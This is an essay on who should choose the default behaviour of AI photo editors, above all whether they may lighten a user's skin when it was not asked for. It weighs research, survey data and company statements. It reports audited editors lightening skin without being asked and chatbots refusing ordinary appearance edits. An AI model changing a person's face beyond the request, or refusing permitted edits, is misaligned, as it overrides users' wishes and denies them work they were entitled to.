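Few laws apply when an editor lightens a customer's own portrait, so for now the company that makes the editor sets the default. A better rule, at least for skin tone, is to leave it unchanged unless the user asks. People who disagree about beauty, markets and regulation can mostly accept that rule, though it is harder to apply when a request is vague or the photo shows someone other than the user.

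### How much a default decides

People tend to keep the option someone has preselected for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* gives this as 27%, which must mean percentage points, since a shift of 0.68 standard deviations would raise an option's share from 50% to about 77%. Some studies found no effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. The effect was stronger in consumer decisions and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

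The average may be too high, because studies with striking results are easier to publish. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. The average effect fell to 0.04 standard deviations, almost zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to emphasizing that average, which does combine defaults with many weaker methods. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58, but this is based on only 14 results, and the plausible range is 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably do influence people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

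An editor's default is also harder to reject than a pre-ticked box on a form, which people can see. Suppose a woman asks for a new background and the editor also lightens her cheeks by three points of L*. She may not notice, and if she does, she can't keep the new background without the lighter cheeks. Keeping the picture therefore doesn't show that she wanted lighter skin, and a company that counts downloads as approval would be counting people who never made a choice.

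### Keep the face unless the user asks

Under this rule, a company doesn't have to decide what counts as beautiful, and users who want smoother skin can ask for it in a sentence. If the editor beautifies by default, users who want to keep their own face have to prevent the change themselves. Seo and colleagues tried using detailed descriptions to do this, but the descriptions also weakened the edits.

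People may expect a portrait to flatter them, and many would be disappointed by a headshot that kept last week's pimple, but the evidence suggests that people do ask for retouching. On the Reddit forum that Taesiri and colleagues studied, more than half of the requests concerned people. Deleting something was the most common kind of edit, at about a third of the total, and people asked to have acne and wrinkles removed. People who can ask this of strangers on the internet can probably ask it of a chatbot. Some customers would be too embarrassed to ask, and for them a company could add a retouching button that is easy to find.

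### Give most users what they prefer

A company has to choose some default, and it could argue that the fairest is the one that pleases the most people. Few users will write careful instructions, so a default that suits nine in ten people saves a lot of trouble.

It isn't clear what most people prefer. In PetaPixel's *Most Surveyed Photographers Use AI for Tedious Tasks, Not Creative Editing* (2026), 78% of the photographers wanted AI to do no more than 70 to 80% of their retouching, and respondents wanted portraits to keep imperfections and wrinkles. *We asked photographers if they want more AI*, a survey by Skylum, which sells photo software, reports that 76% of Skylum's mobile users adjust or tone down the AI's suggestions and that 92% of photographers want natural-looking results. Neither group is typical of people who type a request into a chatbot. "Natural" is also ambiguous. PetaPixel's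 photographers wanted retouching to be nearly invisible, which a company could take as a reason to change faces slightly without mentioning it.

Other research shows that people like some retouching. In *BeautyGRPO* (2026), which presents a face-retouching model, 100 participants chose their favourite of five retouched versions of each of 20 portraits. The new model won 63% of the votes. Its developers criticise rival models for smoothing so heavily that skin loses its texture, so participants may have preferred a lighter touch. The five versions' shares add up to 100%, so the untouched portrait either wasn't an option or got no votes. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) describes people editing their own photos with AI, mostly to restore or correct them. Of 105 edits, 18 concerned a person's appearance and 16 the face. These participants asked for the changes to faces rather than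 getting them by default.

Nobody appears to have asked ordinary users whether they want an editor to change their skin tone when they request something else.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for asking people which edits they prefer. Taesiri and colleagues had 122 people compare AI edits with human edits, and people preferred the human edit about two thirds of the time. An automatic aesthetic score rose in 68% of the AI edits that people preferred and 65% of those they didn't, so a rise in the score barely distinguished the two groups.

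Even a perfect survey of users could lead to a default that serves a minority badly. Suppose 80% of an editor's users have fairly light skin and like a slight brightening, while the other 20% have dark skin and hate it. If the majority's preference sets the default, only the dark-skinned users get one they dislike. A defender of majority preference could fix much of this by asking people about edits of their own portraits and counting the answers separately for each skin tone. If most dark-skinned users preferred the lighter versions, the case for the default would be much stronger, although colorism might have shaped that preference too.

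### Let each user set a preference

Some people love their freckles and others don't, and a personal setting lets both get the look they want. The technology exists at least in research, where *PALATE* (2026) describes a system that learns each user's taste in portrait retouching and applies it to later photos. It learns by choosing among professionally retouched versions, so it may not suit someone who wants no retouching at all.

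Personal settings still need a default, and whoever picks it decides for the many people who will never open the settings page. A company could avoid this by asking every user once, with no answer already selected, though this would be a small nuisance. What the company asks would still matter. A slider running from darker to lighter skin would look much like the shade cards in early Fair & Lovely advertisements and would suggest that skin tone is something to adjust, while a simple switch for smoothing and blemishes would avoid that suggestion.

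The setting also belongs to the person with the account, who may be editing a photo of someone else.

### Follow local norms

Beauty standards differ between cultures, as Zang and colleagues note in their survey of image editing, and an editor with one worldwide default applies one group's taste everywhere. That group can be small. According to the survey, the developers of Step1X, whose editor was one of the three in Seo and colleagues' audit, collected public examples of beautified portraits and had human editors enhance some portraits by hand. These examples were for explicit beautification requests, so they don't explain the lightening in the audit, but they show where a model's standard for an "enhanced" face can come from. A user in Lagos or Lima might reasonably prefer a local standard.

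Zang and colleagues also say that standards vary between individuals, which is the main difficulty with a national default. A default for India would edit the portrait of a woman in Chennai who campaigns against fairness creams to suit the taste she campaigns against. The local norm may also be harmful in itself. The families in the West Bengal marriage study preferred lighter-skinned brides, and an editor that followed them would apply that preference to every woman's portrait.

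In an interview with the University of Birmingham, the philosopher Heather Widdows, who wrote *Perfect Me* (2018), argues that local beauty ideals are converging on a global one, which becomes more demanding as the alternatives disappear. If she is right, setting defaults by country would increasingly make people look the same everywhere.

An editor can still reasonably follow local taste when a user asks to look smart for a wedding, because clothes, make-up and poses differ from place to place. It can adjust these without changing the user's skin tone.

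### Set a floor

Regulators, or people from the groups most affected, could set a minimum standard for every company, such as a limit on how much an editor may lighten skin when the instruction doesn't mention skin tone. Lee and colleagues already apply similar limits to their training data, with stricter ones for darker skin. Companies that met the standard could still compete on taste.

In a policy briefing, Widdows (2019) argues that governments should treat beauty as a matter of public health, because the harms also reach people who never alter their own bodies. As more people modify their bodies, modified bodies become normal, and everyone else has to do more to look ordinary. A review of Widdows's book *Perfect Me* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises it for neglecting power and privilege. That is a serious gap when the subject is skin tone, but research on colorism fills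 much of it by showing who gains from lighter skin and who loses.

It is harder to decide who speaks for a community. Korean and foreign K-pop fans disagreed about the right skin colour for the same singers, and Indian women's groups protested against fairness creams that millions of Indian women bought. A floor avoids some of this conflict if it covers only unrequested changes, because women who wanted lighter skin could still ask for it. A fixed limit would also have to allow for changes in lighting.

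### Choice under pressure

Most of these proposals rely on what people choose, and philosophers who write about beauty question how free such choices are. Widdows argues that the beauty ideal has become an ethical ideal, so people see falling short of it as a personal failing. In an interview with Penaluna for the magazine Guernica, she says this is hidden under a "language of choice and fun". On her account, a user who says she is lightening her portrait "for me" may be sincere but have had few real options.

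In *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008), the Cambridge political philosopher Clare Chambers argues that a person's choice does not make a practice just if society pressures people into it and it leaves them worse off than those who choose differently. Using a cream that contains mercury meets both conditions. A lightened photo is less clear, because the pressure exists but the woman who asks for the edit may benefit, for instance by getting more replies to a matrimonial advertisement. Much of the harm falls on women who send unaltered photos, so Widdows's idea of communal harm fits this case better than Chambers's test.

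Another reason to distrust stated preferences is that people adjust them to what they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Something similar would happen if every editor lightened skin and users with dark skin gradually stopped minding. A company that surveyed them then would find them satisfied. The fable fits wanting lighter skin less well if, as Hunter argues, lighter skin brings real advantages.

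None of this justifies an editor that refuses every request for lighter skin. Refusing would be paternalistic, because it assumes an adult doesn't know her own mind and overrides her choice for her own good. She may have an ordinary reason, such as a badly underexposed photo. Companies that lighten skin unasked are open to the same charge, since they act on their own idea of what is good for the customer before she has chosen anything.

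### Four hard cases

The five positions lead to different results in four difficult situations.

| Who decides | A user asks for lighter skin | "Make me look good" | An employer edits an employee's photo | A portrait in flattering light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source photo, unless the user asks | Lighten it | Improve the light and clothes, keep the face | Keep the face | Change the light, and let the skin change only as the light requires |
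| Most users | Lighten it by a popular amount | Apply popular retouching | Do what most customers like | Use the most popular lighting |
| Each user | Lighten it | Follow the saved setting | Follow the employer's setting, unless the employee has a say | Follow the saved setting |
| Local norms | Lighten it where that is acceptable | Apply the local idea of looking good | Follow local custom | Use the local portrait style |
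| A regulator or community | Usually lighten it | Retouch, but don't lighten | Require the employee's consent | Allow it within limits |

When a user explicitly asks for lighter skin, nearly everyone agrees that the editor should do it. The exceptions would be a very strict regulator or a country whose norms had turned against lightening. The editor should not change anything else, such as the shape of the nose, because the user didn't ask for it.

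The positions differ most over vague requests. Taesiri and colleagues list a sample request in which a user asks whether someone can "colorize and touch up my grandma". A human editor who knew the family would have some idea how far to go, but a stranger has to guess. Forum users posted nearly four edits per request, and whoever asked could pick one. An AI editor could also offer several versions and always include one with the face unchanged. That would satisfy anyone who wants the user to decide, and even a company that cares only about popularity would learn what people choose when they can see the alternatives.

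When an employer or platform edits someone else's picture, the customer is not the person pictured. Rhiannon Morgan did not ask for smooth skin in her workplace newsletter. The usual arguments for following the customer's wishes don't apply, since a manager's taste is no evidence of what an employee wants. People who think users should decide for themselves and people who want to preserve the face should both agree that the person pictured decides. An editor therefore should not treat a manager's request to lighten an employee as if the employee had made it. Because the editor usually can't tell who is in the photo, the employer has to ask the employee, and an unchanged face is the safest default when nobody has.

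Lighting is the one case where changing how skin looks is part of the craft. *Put down the Photoshop brushes*, a portrait photographer's article in Digital Camera World, favors soft light over heavy retouching because soft light makes skin look smoother but leaves some of its texture. An editor asked for studio lighting may do the same, and skin will often look lighter as a result. This change is fair if the neck, the shirt and the wall brighten to match. All five positions can accept this test, but it misses one problem. If "flattering" light in the training pictures mostly means light that suits pale skin, an editor could follow the physics correctly and still choose lighting that a good photographer would not use for a dark-skinned sitter.

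### Is an unchanged face neutral?

An editor that copies a face exactly also copies the camera designers' decisions, which may suit some skin tones better than others, as Kodak's film did. An exact copy of a photo therefore may not show what the person looks like. If a phone has made a Black man look darker and greyer than he is, or has smoothed and lightened his skin, an editor that keeps every pixel of his face keeps those distortions.

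This is a good reason not to call the rule neutral, but a weak reason to reject it. The user has seen the source photo and chosen to upload it, so he is at least familiar with its faults. An editor that tried to restore the "true" colour would need information about what the man looks like, and without it would probably use an average face from its training data. He can correct the exposure himself or ask the editor to. Companies could also offer exposure correction as a separate step that adjusts the whole picture and shows the user the result before anything else changes.

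Chambers's *Intact* (2022) helps explain why a rule can be worth having without being neutral. It defends the unmodified body, which Chambers and Earp (2023) discuss as a political principle in *Can Our Bodies Ever Be Good Enough?* The principle is that people should not have to change their bodies to be acceptable. It does not describe anyone's actual body, since everybody eats, exercises and cuts their hair, and Chambers does not want to stop people who decide to change theirs. Applied to an image editor, the principle supports treating the face in the photo as good enough to start from. That is a judgment about how to treat people, and a company that adopts it should say so instead of claiming to have no view.

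### What the makers say

Google's public statements come close to this principle. In *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Sharon and Brichtova (2025) promise edits that work "all while keeping you, you" and write that "subtle flaws matter" in pictures of people the user knows. In Google's *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images*, Sharon says the company has moved on from pictures that look like "your AI distant cousin". Sharon and Brichtova also invite users to try themselves out in different professions, a kind of request that led three other companies' editors to lighten skin in Seo and colleagues' audit. Google is therefore promising a good likeness for edits that carry a high risk of changing how a person looks.

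OpenAI says more about which requests it allows. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained the policy for ChatGPT's new image generator in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (March 2025). Jang wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or "make this person heavier", and Jang thought the refusals wrongly implied that those features were offensive. The same reasoning applies to requests for darker or lighter skin, though Jang doesn't mention skin tone. In the BBC Wales test, some chatbots refused to make a person with a visible difference look "normal" and others did it, which suggests that companies still disagree about such requests.

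OpenAI also let public figures opt out of being depicted, so that it would not have to judge who was important enough to protect. This is a useful precedent for the employer's photo because it gives the person in the picture a say. But an employee whose manager uploads a staff portrait has no similar way to opt out.

A company can decline to judge what users ask for and still decide what they get when they don't specify. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its general statement of how its models should behave, lists "choosing sensible defaults" as a principle and lets users and developers override many of those defaults. OpenAI has also deliberately set defaults for people's appearance before. It disclosed in its *DALL E 3 System Card* that it had tuned the way ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts so that they specified more diverse people.

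OpenAI has not published a similar decision about retouching. Its GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide includes a sample prompt for a picture of an elderly sailor with wrinkles and visible pores, ending "No glamorization, no heavy retouching." The prompt is for creating a new picture, not editing a photo, but a developer would hardly need that sentence if the model never glamorised people on its own. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that the new version preserved people's likeness much better than the old one, though this is only one newsroom's impression.
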